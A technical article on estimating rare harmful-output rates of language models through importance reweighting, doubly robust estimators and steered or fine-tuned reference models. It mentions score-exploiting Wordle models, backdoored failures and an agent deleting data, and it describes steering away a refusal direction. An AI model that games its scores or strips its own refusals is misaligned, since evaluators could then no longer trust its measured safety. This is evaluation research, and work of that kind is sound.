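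Landesberg and Narayan explain that the reference model rarely produced answers typical of the other models, so coverage was only 19% to 49%. Low coverage is probably only part of the explanation. With α at 0.9, the coverage term in the error limit, α/√β, is between 1.3 and 2.1 for these three set-ups. Landesberg and Narayan calculate that their standard errors were inflated by factors of 24 to 61, so most of the inflation must come from unequal weights. The set-up with the best coverage, 49%, also had the largest inflation factor.

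Stabilisation itself probably contributed. If a developer sets every weight to 1, ESS is 100% and the estimate is the reference model's own average. In Case A, that would mean reporting a harmful-answer rate of 2% instead of one in 100,000. Flattening the weights moves the estimate towards that average and raises ESS. The other results fit this explanation. Stabilised estimates had a typical error of 0.025, compared with 0.160 for raw weights and 0.022 for fresh answers. The 0.025 figure leaves out the unhelpful set-up, and the other set-ups had similar true scores, so estimates that all stayed near the reference model's average would be nearly right but useless for ranking. ESS and k-hat should therefore always come from the raw weights.

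### Low readings in Wordle and sepsis treatment

An experiment from August 2026, *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, shows what low readings look like when the probabilities are exact. A small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, played Wordle by choosing from 156 words, so the author could calculate the probability of every guess. The reference model played 2,000 games, choosing at random 15% of the time so that every word always had some chance of being picked. The author reweighted these games to estimate how other versions of the model would score on a deliberately flawed measure of success, then had those versions play to find their true scores. The author decided in advance to trust an estimate only if the ESS was at least 5% of the sample size.

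| Version | ESS | Self-normalised estimate | Unnormalised estimate | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly different training | 0.64 | 0.397 | 0.395–0.413 | 0.385–0.401 |
| Trained on the flawed score, did not exploit it | 0.48 | 0.396 | 0.398 | 0.382 |
| Worse player | 0.12 | 0.365 | 0.358 | 0.355 |
| Better player | 0.03 | 0.492 | 0.444 | 0.492 |
| Mild exploiter | 0.00 | 0.321 | 0.415 | 0.443 |
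| Exploiter that still solves games | 0.00 | 0.507 | 0.194 | 0.524 |
| Strong exploiter | 0.00 | 0.525 | 0.250 | 0.525 |

The three estimates that passed were all within about 0.015 of the true score. Those that failed ranged from exactly right to 0.12 too low. An estimate with a low ESS may therefore still be accurate, but the developer has no way of knowing. The unnormalised estimates that failed were all too low, as expected from the earlier discussion of heavy-tailed weights.

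The author had hoped that a collapse in ESS would identify models that had learned to exploit the score. ESS was 0.00 for all three such models, but it also fell below the threshold for the better player, which had improved without exploiting the score, and stayed above it for the worse player. ESS measures how far a model has moved from the reference model, regardless of the reason.

The published figures also show that the average weight can be a useful diagnostic. For the exploiter that still solves games, the largest weight was only 64. ESS is at least the sum of the weights divided by the largest weight. Since ESS was below 0.005 of 2,000 games, or 10 games, the sum must have been below 640 and the average weight below 0.32. An average so far from 1 indicates that the logged games rarely resembled this model's own.

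This was a single run with one small model, and it estimated average scores instead of rare events. The good estimates show that reweighting can work when two models are close, but they don't establish 0.05 as a safe threshold elsewhere.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used hospital records to evaluate language models that recommend treatment for sepsis. Every four hours, a model chose one of 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. Out of 500 patients, the ESS was 2.1 for an untuned language model and 1.9 for the proposed system, where one patient carried about two-thirds of the total weight. Both ESS values would probably be even lower without the paper's limit on the ratio at each decision, which was a factor of 20.

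Each patient had only about ten treatment decisions, far fewer than the tokens in an ordinary answer, yet even a simple network trained to imitate the clinicians had an ESS of 2.5. Only the model of the clinicians' behaviour that supplied the denominators had a perfect ESS, 500 out of 500. Pei and colleagues point out that this follows automatically from dividing the model's probabilities by themselves and does not show that the model describes the clinicians correctly. They combine the weights with a model of patient outcomes and treat agreement between two methods as stronger evidence than either alone.

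At a second hospital, they blended each system with the clinicians' estimated behaviour until the weights passed two checks. ESS had to be at least 10% of the number of patients and never below ten, and no patient could have more than 10% of the total weight. This produces usable weights, but the estimate then describes the blend, not the original system. Blending a tuned model with its base model would change the rate of the rare failure being estimated.

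### Case B passes almost every check

If the two models in Case B agree on everything except the event, every harmless output has a weight of 0.999. A run of 10,000 base-model outputs almost always contains only harmless outputs, so the estimate is zero and ESS is 100%. Because the weights are all equal, they have no tail for k-hat to measure. With slight rounding noise in the weights, k-hat would be near zero. Coverage is 90%, the same as for two identical models.

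The problem lowers the average weight slightly, from 1 to 0.999, and the missing 0.001 is exactly the probability of the event. But detecting a gap that small with 10,000 samples would require a standard error of about 0.0005, so the weights of whole answers could vary by only about 5%. Rounding differences alone can make the weights of 200-token answers vary by far more than that. Even if the gap were detectable, it would show only that something was missing, not whether it was harmful.

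Of these diagnostics, only the event ESS helps, because it can't be computed when there are no events. In practice, this means counting the events first. Counting doesn't help when the base model produces only some of the tuned model's failures, as in the earlier example where nine in ten failures came from a backdoor. The table compares typical readings, assuming that the models' harmless answers match.

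| | Case A, forms match | Case A, unusual form missing from the run | Case B | Nine in ten failures from a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Estimate | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |
| ESS, all outputs | 98% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Event ESS | 200 | 200 | No events | 200 |
| k-hat | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Average weight | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 1.00 |
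| Target-typicality coverage | 88% | 88% | 90% | 88% |

The first column contains nothing that distinguishes it from the second or the fourth, where the estimates are too low by factors of two and ten.

The developer should not use the estimate if event ESS is too low for the error they can accept, or if the event weights have a k-hat above the limit. Low ESS over all outputs rules out the self-normalised estimate but not necessarily the one that divides by n. Good ESS and k-hat values describe only the weights in the sample. Yang and colleagues use ESS while training a reference model to decide how strongly to limit the model's drift. They compute it over the whole batch at first, then within the event once events are common enough. They warn that the observed weights still "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths".

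## Adding an outcome model: doubly robust estimates

Reweighting often fails because the base model's samples lack some of the tuned model's failures. The developer may have other information about those failures, such as a low-compute classifier that recognises them or a record of prompts that have caused failures before. An outcome model turns this information into a predicted probability of the event. The doubly robust estimator combines these predictions with the weighted samples.

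### Building the estimate

Let g(y) be the outcome model's prediction, between 0 and 1, that output y is an event, and let G be the average of g over outputs of the tuned model. G alone is called the direct or plug-in estimate. It is wrong by the average error of the predictions.

Labelled samples from the reference model can correct it. The developer takes the error h(y) − g(y) for each sample, multiplies it by the importance weight and adds the average to G:

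estimate = G + (1/n) Σ w(yᵢ)[h(yᵢ) − g(yᵢ)].

In the toy case from the first section, suppose the outcome model predicts 0.01 for a refusal, 0.5 for a vague harmful answer and 1 for a detailed one. G is then 0.01059, more than ten times the true rate of 0.001. A thousand draws from q contain, on average, 800 refusals, each with a weight of 1.249 and an error of −0.01, and 40 vague answers, each with a weight of 0.02 and an error of 0.5. The detailed answers have no error. The correction is therefore −0.00959, and adding it to G gives an estimate of exactly 0.001.

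Schweisthal and colleagues trace the estimator to 1994 work on missing data by Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao, and to Dudík, Langford and Li, who applied it to policy evaluation in 2011. Xiang and colleagues also cite Jiang and Li's 2016 version for sequences of decisions, in which the outcome model makes a new prediction at every step, so each correction is weighted only by the probability ratios up to that step. This helps less if the event depends on the last few tokens, because the last corrections still have nearly the full weight.

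### Why the bias is a product of two errors

Suppose the developer has only approximate weights v(y) instead of the exact w(y) = p(y)/q(y). Since p(y) = q(y)w(y), the error of the direct estimate is

G − μ = Σ q(y) w(y) [g(y) − h(y)].

The correction averages Σ q(y) v(y) [h(y) − g(y)]. Adding the two gives

bias = Σ q(y) [w(y) − v(y)] [g(y) − h(y)].

Each term in the bias is an error in the weights times an error in the predictions. The bias is therefore zero if either the weights or the predictions are right everywhere, which is why the estimator is called doubly robust. The size of the bias is at most the product of the root mean square errors of the weights and the predictions over q.

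*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) uses this product to show when confidence intervals are valid. The product has to shrink faster than one over the square root of the sample size, which happens if each error shrinks slightly faster than one over the fourth root. Two mediocre models can therefore be enough to estimate an average rating. The same bound is much less reassuring for a rare event, because errors of 0.1 in each part allow a bias of up to 0.01, a thousand times a rate of 10⁻⁵.

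If the developer can compute exact token probabilities for both models, the weights are exact and the bias is zero however bad the outcome model is. The outcome model then affects only the variance, which for the correction is

(1/n) × {Σ q(y) w(y)² [h(y) − g(y)]² − (μ − G)²}.

Good predictions make the squared errors smaller than in ordinary reweighting, where g = 0, and bad predictions make them larger. Predicting the same constant c for every output adds c × (1 − average weight) to the reweighted estimate. If c equals the true rate, the variance is the same as for the self-normalised estimate. As shown in the section on computing the weights, this variance is higher than that of ordinary reweighting whenever reweighting needs fewer samples than counting.

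### Fitting and correcting on separate data

If the developer fits the outcome model to the same labelled samples used to compute the correction, the model's errors on those samples will look too small. A flexible enough model could memorise every label, leaving no errors to correct.

In the less favourable version of Case A, where half of the tuned model's harmful answers take an unusual form, one such answer among 10,000 samples adds 10⁻⁵ to the reweighted estimate. An outcome model that has memorised that answer predicts 1 for it, so the error is 0 and the answer adds nothing to the correction. But the outcome model may not recognise other answers of the same form. If so, G leaves them out too, and the estimate loses its only evidence of that form.

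Guerdan and colleagues avoid this with cross-fitting. They split the labelled data into several parts, compute each part's correction with models fitted to the other parts, and average the results. This way, every label is used for both fitting and correction.

### What can predict a text's outcome

One option is to calibrate a cheap judge to a more expensive one. Landesberg and Narayan scored every answer with both GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much. They then fitted a non-decreasing curve to predict the GPT-5 score from the GPT-4.1 nano score, using the GPT-5 scores for 5% to 100% of the answers, depending on the run. Adding answer length as an input improved their rankings, because language model judges often give long answers higher scores regardless of quality.

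Another option is a probe, a small classifier that takes the tuned model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text) as input. A developer can also predict the event from the prompt alone or from the first part of an answer.

Predicting from early information helps with rare events because the developer also has to compute G. Suppose a judge needs the whole answer and is always right. G is then the share of the tuned model's outputs that are events. The judge reduces the number of labels needed, but estimating G still takes as many outputs as plain sampling, or ten million for a 10% error at a rate of 10⁻⁵. Suppose instead that one partial answer in 1,000 is risky, that a risky one leads to the event 1% of the time, and that the outcome model predicts these chances correctly. Averaging its predictions over 100,000 partial answers would give the same 10% error. This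 saving depends on getting the 1% right. Liu and colleagues avoid this dependence by using scores of partial answers only to direct their sampling.

### When labels are expensive but samples are cheap

A developer who can run the tuned model may not need importance weights at all. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* describes prediction-powered inference (2026), in which an expert labels a small random sample of outputs and a predictor scores many more from the same distribution. The estimate is

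(λ/U) Σ g(unlabelled outputs) + (1/L) Σ [h − λg](labelled outputs),

where U and L are the numbers of unlabelled and labelled outputs. It is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if g is biased. Setting λ to 0 ignores the predictor, and a well-chosen λ ensures that the variance is no higher than with labels alone.

When an event is rare, it is better to have experts label suspicious outputs. Suppose the developer draws ten million outputs, the event occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁵, and a cheap judge flags all 100 events along with one in every 1,000 harmless outputs. Experts would have to label about 10,100 outputs instead of ten million. If the judge missed ten of the events, a random check of 10,000 unflagged outputs would find one of them only about 1% of the time. The estimate would then usually be 10% too low, but about once in a hundred runs it would be about eleven times the true value, because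 each output in the random check represents about 1,000 unflagged outputs.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a content platform's system that works on this principle. The system samples risky and widely viewed content more often, has a language model label the sample, and weights the results to keep them unbiased. It has run daily for over a year, but the absolute rates for sensitive policies are confidential.

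If the developer has only logged outputs from the reference model, G must come from reweighting as well. Using the same n outputs for both parts gives

(1/n) Σ wg + (1/n) Σ w(h − g) = (1/n) Σ wh.

An outcome model can help only if the average prediction uses more outputs than the labelled ones. Otherwise, the predictions cancel, leaving the ordinary reweighted estimate. Extra unlabelled outputs from q could be used, but their weights are just as uneven.

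### False alarms outnumber the event

An outcome model that is excellent by ordinary standards can make an estimate of a rare event much less accurate. In the favourable version of Case A, reweighting 10,000 base-model outputs gives a relative error of 7%. Suppose the developer adds a judge that recognises every harmful answer and wrongly flags only one harmless answer in 1,000. G is then about 0.00101, a hundred times the true rate. The correction has to remove the extra 0.001 using about ten false alarms in the sample, and that number varies by about three from run to run. The estimate is still unbiased, but its standard error is 0.00032, or 32 times the true rate. The variance is lowest when λ is almost exactly zero, so the developer would do best to ignore the judge.

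Measuring the false alarm rate separately takes too many labels. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) relates the share of outputs that a judge flags to the true rate:

flagged share = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate,

where FPR is the share of harmless outputs it flags and TPR is the share of events it flags. To recover a rate of 10⁻⁵ within 10%, the developer must know the FPR to within about one in a million. With an FPR of 0.001 this takes about a billion labelled harmless outputs, a hundred times as many labels as plain counting.

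Real judges can have false positive rates much higher than 1 in 1,000. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 language models as safety judges of conversations with AI companions. The judges' false positive rates ranged from 3% to 90%, with GPT-5.4 at 26% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 23%. Such conversations may be harder to judge than ordinary traffic, but even 3% is 3,000 times the event rate in Case A.

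Training a better predictor requires examples of the event. In Case A, 10,000 outputs from the base model contain about 200 harmful answers, but on average only 0.5 answers of the unusual form. A predictor trained on them mostly learns what the base model's harmful answers look like.

Heavy-tailed weights are a problem for doubly robust estimates too. Xiang and colleagues prove that when the average weight in a sample is close to zero, the correction becomes negligible and the error of the direct estimate remains. In the 200-token example from earlier sections, 10,000 samples often have an average weight of about 0.23. If every prediction is too low by 0.1, the correction in such a run adds only 0.023, which leaves 77% of the error. Occasional runs with a very large weight overcorrect, so the errors cancel on average.

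### Case B: the outcome model decides the answer

In Case B, the tuned model shows an exploit once in 1,000 outputs and the base model once in ten million. The weights are exact, so the doubly robust estimate is unbiased. Yet 99.9% of runs with 10,000 base-model outputs contain no exploit, and in those runs the correction can only remove the outcome model's false alarms.

Suppose the outcome model predicts 0.002 on average for harmless outputs, and the developer has enough unlabelled outputs from the tuned model to know G precisely. The estimate then depends on what the outcome model predicts for the exploits.

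| Average prediction for exploits | G | Correction in a typical run | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0030 | −0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| 0.5 | 0.0025 | −0.0020 | 0.0005 |
| 0.002, same as harmless outputs | 0.0020 | −0.0020 | 0.000002 |

The true rate is 0.001 in every row. An outcome model trained on the base model's labels has no examples of the exploit to learn from, so the last row is the most likely result. As with reweighting alone, the average over many runs is correct only because of the rare runs that contain an exploit.

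A judge that detects the exploit produces the correct estimate, as the first row shows, but all the information comes from scoring the tuned model's outputs. Ten thousand of those outputs would contain about ten exploits, so an expert could count them by labelling the outputs the judge flagged, without using the base model.

The table also assumes that false alarms are equally common in both models' harmless outputs. If the tuned model has a harmless habit that the base model lacks, and the judge flags it as the exploit, those false alarms stay in the estimate.

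Parulekar and Liu observed a similar contrast in small transformers, although none of the methods they compared was doubly robust. Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that triggered the rarest events, so it estimated their probability as zero. Methods that model the activations avoided these zeros but were biased in other ways. One tended to overestimate the probability of rare events because it treated parts of the activations as independent. Parulekar and Liu argue that such a method can still be the better choice when underestimating a risk is much worse than overestimating it. That argument requires knowing the direction of the bias, which a developer in Case B usually doesn't know.

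### Tests on average quality

Most of the evidence on doubly robust estimates for language models comes from estimating averages such as accuracy, where every output contributes and an error of 0.01 is small.

Schweisthal and colleagues tested the estimator on best-of-N selection, where an answer's weight depends only on how its score ranks. For each logged answer, they draw a pool of other answers to the same prompt and count how many score lower. If L of M do, and there are no ties, the estimated weight is

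N × C(L, N − 1)/C(M, N − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that the logged answer would beat N − 1 rivals chosen at random from the pool. This estimate of the weight is unbiased for any pool of at least N − 1 answers. The same pool also supplies the average prediction, so the outcome model does not cancel out.

With N = 256 and 511 other answers, the top-ranked answer has a weight of 256, the next about 128 and the one after that about 64. Weights this uneven make the effective sample size (ESS) small. On 3,973 school mathematics problems with one labelled answer each, the ESS fell from 3,973 at N = 1 to about 25 at N = 256.

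In a simulation with 4,096 labelled answers, Schweisthal and colleagues made the outcome model overrate a group of rarely drawn, low-quality answers by 0.4. The scorer also favoured these answers, so the system chose them more often as N grew.

| N | Method | Bias | Width of 95% interval | Intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Outcome model alone | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0% |
| 8 | Reweighting alone | 0.002 | 0.097 | 94.0% |
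| 8 | Doubly robust | 0.001 | 0.052 | 94.7% |
| 256 | Outcome model alone | 0.369 | 0.004 | 0% |
| 256 | Reweighting alone | 0.002 | 0.377 | 88.7% |
| 256 | Doubly robust | 0.003 | 0.455 | 94.0% |

The correction removed nearly all the bias, as the theory predicts. But at N = 256 the doubly robust intervals were wider than those from reweighting alone, because the outcome model's errors occurred on the answers with the largest weights.

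On the mathematics problems, the outcome model was better, and reweighting alone gave intervals 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide as the doubly robust ones at N = 256. However, the doubly robust intervals contained the true accuracy only 75% to 90% of the time, compared with 92% to 95% for reweighting. The outcome model alone had the smallest typical error in all six combinations of models, but its intervals never contained the true accuracy. An error of 0.02 is small when estimating accuracy, but it would be 2,000 times the event rate in Case A.

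The results are more sensitive to the weights when the developer has to estimate them. Guerdan and colleagues estimated the average rating that one group of people would give to a set of conversations, using ratings by a different group on different conversations. Their outcome model used ratings from a language model told to answer as a person with a given background. They compared two doubly robust versions that differed in how they learned the weights. One version estimated the components of each weight separately and divided them. The other looked for a function b that minimises

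average of b² over q − 2 × (average of b over p).

This equals the average of (b − w)² over q, minus a constant, so the best b is the weight w, and no noisy division is needed. On conversations rated for harmfulness, the second version's intervals contained the true average 86% of the time, compared with 32% for the first.

Xiang and colleagues replace probability ratios with optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. Their method, OTROPE, represents each answer as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. It then weights the labelled answers to match a sample of the new model's answers as closely as possible. The weights always add up to 1, so the correction can't shrink towards zero as it does when probability ratios are near zero. In estimating how often people preferred GPT-4's answers to those of other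 models, OTROPE had an average error of 0.049, compared with 0.088 for a doubly robust estimate and 0.414 for reweighting alone. Both baselines used weights estimated by a classifier because token probabilities were unavailable, so the comparison does not show how they would have performed with exact weights.

OTROPE also assumes that similar texts have similar prediction errors. A command that deletes a test file may look very similar to one that runs it, so this assumption could fail for the behaviours that matter most. The matching is too coarse for rare events, because a sample of 1,000 answers from the tuned model would almost never contain an event with a rate of 10⁻⁵, and there would usually be nothing to match the labelled harmful answers to.

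On the Chatbot Arena prompts, the doubly robust estimate put pairs of set-ups in the right order 94.1% of the time. The direct estimate, which used only fresh answers and the calibrated judge, did so 94.4% of the time. Landesberg and Narayan had expected the doubly robust estimate to do better. With raw weights, it was right 79.1% of the time, so the best weighted correction was one whose weights were smoothed until the correction barely changed the direct estimate.

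The direct estimate depends on whether the judge's calibration holds for the new model. Landesberg and Narayan test this by collecting 50 to 200 costly labels on the new model's answers and checking whether the average error is zero. The deliberately unhelpful set-up failed the test because its calibrated scores were 0.31 too high. The test would reveal almost nothing about an event with a rate of 10⁻⁵, because a sample of 200 labelled answers would include such an event in only about 1 of every 500 tests.

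### A test on rare events

No published study seems to have tested a doubly robust estimator on rare harmful outputs of a language model. The closest evidence comes from card fraud. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) estimated the fraud rate in a set of 142,404 transactions, of which 223 (about 0.16%) were fraudulent. They compared methods that combine a classifier's predictions with a limited number of labels. Some methods picked transactions to label at random, and others favoured those the classifier was uncertain about. The weights were exact because the researchers set the labelling probabilities.

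With 3,560 labels, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.1% of the time when labelling was random, with or without the classifier's predictions. They did so 63.4%, 64.6% and 82.0% of the time for the three methods that used the classifier to guide the labelling.

Wu, Nair and colleagues suggest that the rarity of fraud is the main cause and that guided labelling may make the problem worse. The classifier gave 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, so the guided methods seldom chose them. Finding one of these frauds would have raised both the estimate and its standard error. A run that missed them all gave too low an estimate and too narrow an interval, as happens in the runs of Case A that miss the unusual form.

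Fraud was also about 150 times as common in this test as harmful answers are in Case A. Random labelling found between five and six frauds per run on average. Labelling the same number of the tuned model's outputs in Case A would find a harmful answer in about one run in 28.

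## Building a reference model that produces the behaviour more often

If the original base model is too far from the tuned model for reweighting to work, a developer who has the tuned model's parameters can copy that model and change the copy just enough to make the event common. Before any change, the copy matches the tuned model, so every weight is 1.

### The ideal reference model

The best possible reference model would produce nothing but events, in the same proportions as the tuned model:

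q*(y) = p(y)h(y)/μ.

Every output would have weight μ, so one sample would be enough. In the variance formula from earlier sections, r would be 1 and χ²ₑ would be 0.

Writing this model down requires already knowing μ. A developer could imitate it by sampling from p and keeping only the events, but that takes 1/μ outputs per event on average, the same as plain sampling.

Generating the ideal model's outputs one token at a time runs into the same problem. Let g(s) be the probability that p goes on to produce the event after the partial answer s. The ideal model would choose the next token u with probability

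q*(u|s) = p(u|s) × g(su)/g(s),

which favours tokens that make the event more likely. Yang and colleagues point out that computing g means summing over every possible continuation, and that GPT-2 Small has about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs of just ten tokens. For an empty partial answer, g is μ itself. Practical methods therefore use a rough substitute for g.

### Steering the tuned model

Angell and colleagues use activation steering, which changes the numbers inside the network as it generates text and needs no training. To find a direction associated with refusal, they record the tuned model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtract one average from the other. They do this at many places in the network and use a separate set of instructions to pick the direction that controls refusal best. If d is that direction, scaled to length 1, the steered model replaces each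 activation vector a with

a − λ(d·a)d.

At λ = 0 nothing changes, and at λ = 1 the direction disappears completely.

For sycophancy and hallucination, the method needs examples of the behaviour itself. The model answers under a system prompt to show the behaviour, and a judge picks out the answers that do. The direction is the average activation on those answers minus the average on answers without the behaviour. The steered model adds this direction to its activations.

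Stronger steering makes the behaviour more common but also makes the outputs less like the tuned model's. Angell and colleagues use two adjustments to reduce this difference.

One way to build the reference model q is to mix the two models' probabilities at every token, giving p a share α. The ratio p/q then can't exceed 1/α at any token. The limit for a whole answer is much looser because the token ratios multiply. With α = 0.5 and 200 tokens, it is about 10⁶⁰.

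Mixing whole answers gives a stronger guarantee. If the developer draws each complete answer y from p with probability α and from the steered model q otherwise, the probability of sampling y is αp(y) + (1 − α)q(y), and no weight can exceed 1/α. However badly the steering works, an even mix never needs more than about twice as many samples as counting, by the worst-case bound from the section on coverage.

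The other adjustment is to switch back to the tuned model after the first t tokens. All later ratios are then 1, so the weight depends only on those t tokens. In the earlier log-normal example, switching after 20 tokens would cut 1 + χ² for a 200-token answer from 485 million to 7.4. This suits models whose safety training mainly changed the first few tokens. It helps little with failures that begin later, and the tuned model may start refusing again after the switch.

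To choose λ, α and t, Angell and colleagues minimise KL(q*‖q), the same divergence whose exponential gives Chatterjee and Diaconis's sample size for a rare event. They generate k outputs under randomly chosen settings, then score each candidate setting φ by

L(φ) = −(1/k) Σ w(yᵢ)h(yᵢ) ln q_φ(yᵢ).

The setting that makes the observed events most likely, with each event counted according to its weight, gets the lowest score. Scoring a setting takes one pass over the existing pilot outputs and no new generation. However, forms of the event that are missing from those outputs don't influence the choice.

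Angell and colleagues used 10% of the requests to choose one setting, which they then applied to all of them. For every model, this setting gave a lower mean squared error than any fixed steering strength they tried. Mean squared error depends mostly on the requests with the highest rates, so it provides little information about accuracy on the rarest events.

### How well counting can check the steered estimates

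Angell and colleagues took their reference rates from the test described earlier, with 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests to which each of the five models gave a harmful answer.

| Model | Single most likely answer | At least once in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
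| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More sampling also changed the ranking. Llama-3.1-8B seemed safer than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 answers per request, and less safe after that.

With 1,000 samples per request, estimates from the steered models generally agreed with these counts. Angell and colleagues report that the saving was 10 to 20 times and that 500 samples were enough to estimate rates around 10⁻⁴.

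They also tested sycophancy and hallucination, using 20 leading but harmless questions for each, such as one about the mating habits of a fictional tree octopus. An answer counted as an event only if another language model scored it at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. Without the coherence requirement, nonsense from a heavily steered model might count. Reweighting was at least as accurate as counting at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer trait.

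The reference rates are too imprecise to test the method on much rarer events. If one of 10,000 sampled answers is harmful, the exact 95% interval for the true rate runs from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, so an estimate could be ten times too low and still fall inside it.

Angell and colleagues also left out requests with no harmful answers among the 10,000. Judging from the table, that was 82% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. Leaving them out distorts the comparison for rare events. A request with a true rate of 10⁻⁵ is included only if a harmful answer appears, which happens in about one run in ten. Its reference rate is then at least 10⁻⁴, so a correct estimate would look at least ten times too low, and an estimate that was ten times too high could look correct.

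Some published estimates are far too low to check by counting. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 is 5 × 10⁻¹², or about one compliant answer in 200 billion. An estimate this low could mean that Phi-4 almost never complies, or that when it does comply, it uses wording that the steered version rarely produces. The sampled weights would be tiny in both cases.

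The estimate for Qwen2.5-7B on the same request is 0, which cannot be exactly right because the model gives every possible answer some probability. Steering produced non-zero estimates for more requests than counting did with twice as many samples, but this is not evidence of accuracy, because a single harmful answer from the steered model is enough to make an estimate non-zero.

All of these tests used models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. For a reasoning model, the weight has to include every token of the reasoning, even if the judge reads only the final answer, so the weights would probably be much more uneven.

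### Training a copy without examples of the event

Steering needs examples, which are hard to get when the event happens once in a billion outputs. Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the tuned model with a method they call Iterative Unalignment. They add LoRA adapters (small sets of trainable parameters) and leave the original parameters unchanged.

The yes/no test cannot guide this training, because the answer is no for nearly every output. Yang and colleagues instead use a surrogate, which they can calculate from the model's token probabilities whether or not the event occurs. If the event is that a certain token appears, the surrogate is that token's average log-probability over all positions in the output. Training can raise this average even if the token has never appeared.

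The final estimate still uses the yes/no test to define the event, so a poor surrogate does not change what the developer is measuring. But it can make the estimate much less precise, especially if it misses some forms of the event. Suppose the event is that an agent gains elevated permissions and deletes important data. A surrogate that rewards any delete command also encourages attempts to delete data without those permissions, which waste some samples. If the surrogate instead misses one way of deleting data, failures of that kind stay rare in the copy, and their weights can be very large.

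For harmful answers, a developer might use a low probability of opening with a refusal as the surrogate. This would miss unusual answers like the one in Case A, which starts as a refusal and then complies.

Yang and colleagues ran a small test of how estimates change when the event being estimated differs from the one the copy was trained to produce. They trained a copy to produce the word "connect" and used it to estimate the rates of related events. The error was lowest for "connect" alone and higher when other words also counted as the event or when the event required additional words.

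Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw 128 outputs from the current copy.
2. Compute the surrogate and a penalty for moving away from the tuned model.
3. Update the adapters to increase the surrogate minus λ times the penalty.
4. Adjust λ according to the effective sample size (ESS).

After 300 rounds, or 38,400 outputs, they freeze the copy and draw fresh outputs for the estimate.

The fourth step requires a label for every training output. Labelling costs nothing when the event is the appearance of a particular word, but if a human or an expensive language model has to judge each output, the 38,400 labels could cost more than the rest of the procedure.

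### Why the penalty uses reverse KL

The penalty should keep χ²ₑ small, since this is the part of the variance that comes from unequal event weights. But training on an estimate of χ²ₑ would be unreliable, because most of χ²ₑ comes from outputs that the copy rarely produces. Yang and colleagues instead use the reverse KL divergence, KL(q‖p), which depends mostly on outputs that the copy produces often and that therefore appear in the sample.

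In the less favourable version of Case A, the reference model rarely produces the unusual form of harmful answer. Suppose the developer knows the probability ratios within the event but happens to draw a sample without that form.

| Divergence between the models' event outputs | True value | Value in a sample without the unusual form |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square, χ²ₑ | 99 | 0.25 |
| Reverse KL | 0.68 nats | 0.69 nats |

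The sample estimate of reverse KL is nearly right, but the reverse KL itself is low even though half of the failures are almost missing. In general, if the reference model omits a share f of the tuned model's failures and covers the rest in the right proportions, the reverse KL within the event is only −ln(1 − f), which is 2.3 nats when nine in ten failures are omitted. The penalty therefore discourages the copy from concentrating on a few outputs but does little to make it cover every form. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty cannot recover forms that the surrogate misses.

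The penalty sums the divergence between the two models' full next-token distributions at every position, which reduces noise. It applies to all outputs, because there may be no events at all early in training. It therefore also discourages making the event more common. Raising an event's rate from 10⁻⁹ to 30% produces a divergence of at least 5.6 nats, even if the copy keeps all the right proportions.

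The strength λ therefore has to balance the two aims. It rises when ESS is below a target and falls when ESS is above it. Until events make up 10% of a batch, the target is 0.5% of the whole batch. ESS cannot fall below one output, which is 0.8% of a batch of 128, so during this phase the rule can only weaken the penalty. Once events reach 10% of a batch, the target for event ESS is 10% of the number of events.

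### Creating a test with known answers

Yang and colleagues chose events whose true rates they could calculate precisely without counting occurrences. Suppose the event is that a token v appears somewhere in the output. Only one position can hold the first appearance of v, so the event's rate is the sum, over all positions, of the probability that v first appears there. For each ordinary output from the tuned model, they added up the probability of v at every position until v appeared. The average of this sum over many outputs is the event's rate.

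Every output contributes to this average, even if the token v never appears in it. If v has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ at each of ten positions, the output contributes 10⁻⁹. With about a million outputs, the standard error was 1.3% for an event with a rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁹. The same outputs also give the rate of every other token in the vocabulary.

If the event is a single token, a developer can use this sum and doesn't need the reference model. If the event requires several words, the sum can handle only the last missing word, so the rates are less precise. The standard errors for the rarest three-word events were 7% and 9%. Yang and colleagues also tested a profanity classifier, for which they had to count occurrences, and the standard errors were as high as 18%.

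### Measuring error in orders of magnitude

Mean squared error can make a useless method look excellent. Relative to the true rate, an underestimate has a squared error of at most 1, while an estimate ten times too high has a squared error of 81 and one a hundred times too high has 9,801. A method that always returned zero would have a relative mean squared error of 1. That is far better than counting events in 128 outputs at a true rate of 10⁻¹⁰, which would have a relative mean squared error of about 78 million because of the very rare runs that contain an event. In one of Yang and colleagues' comparisons, the token with the worst estimates showed the largest improvement over counting.

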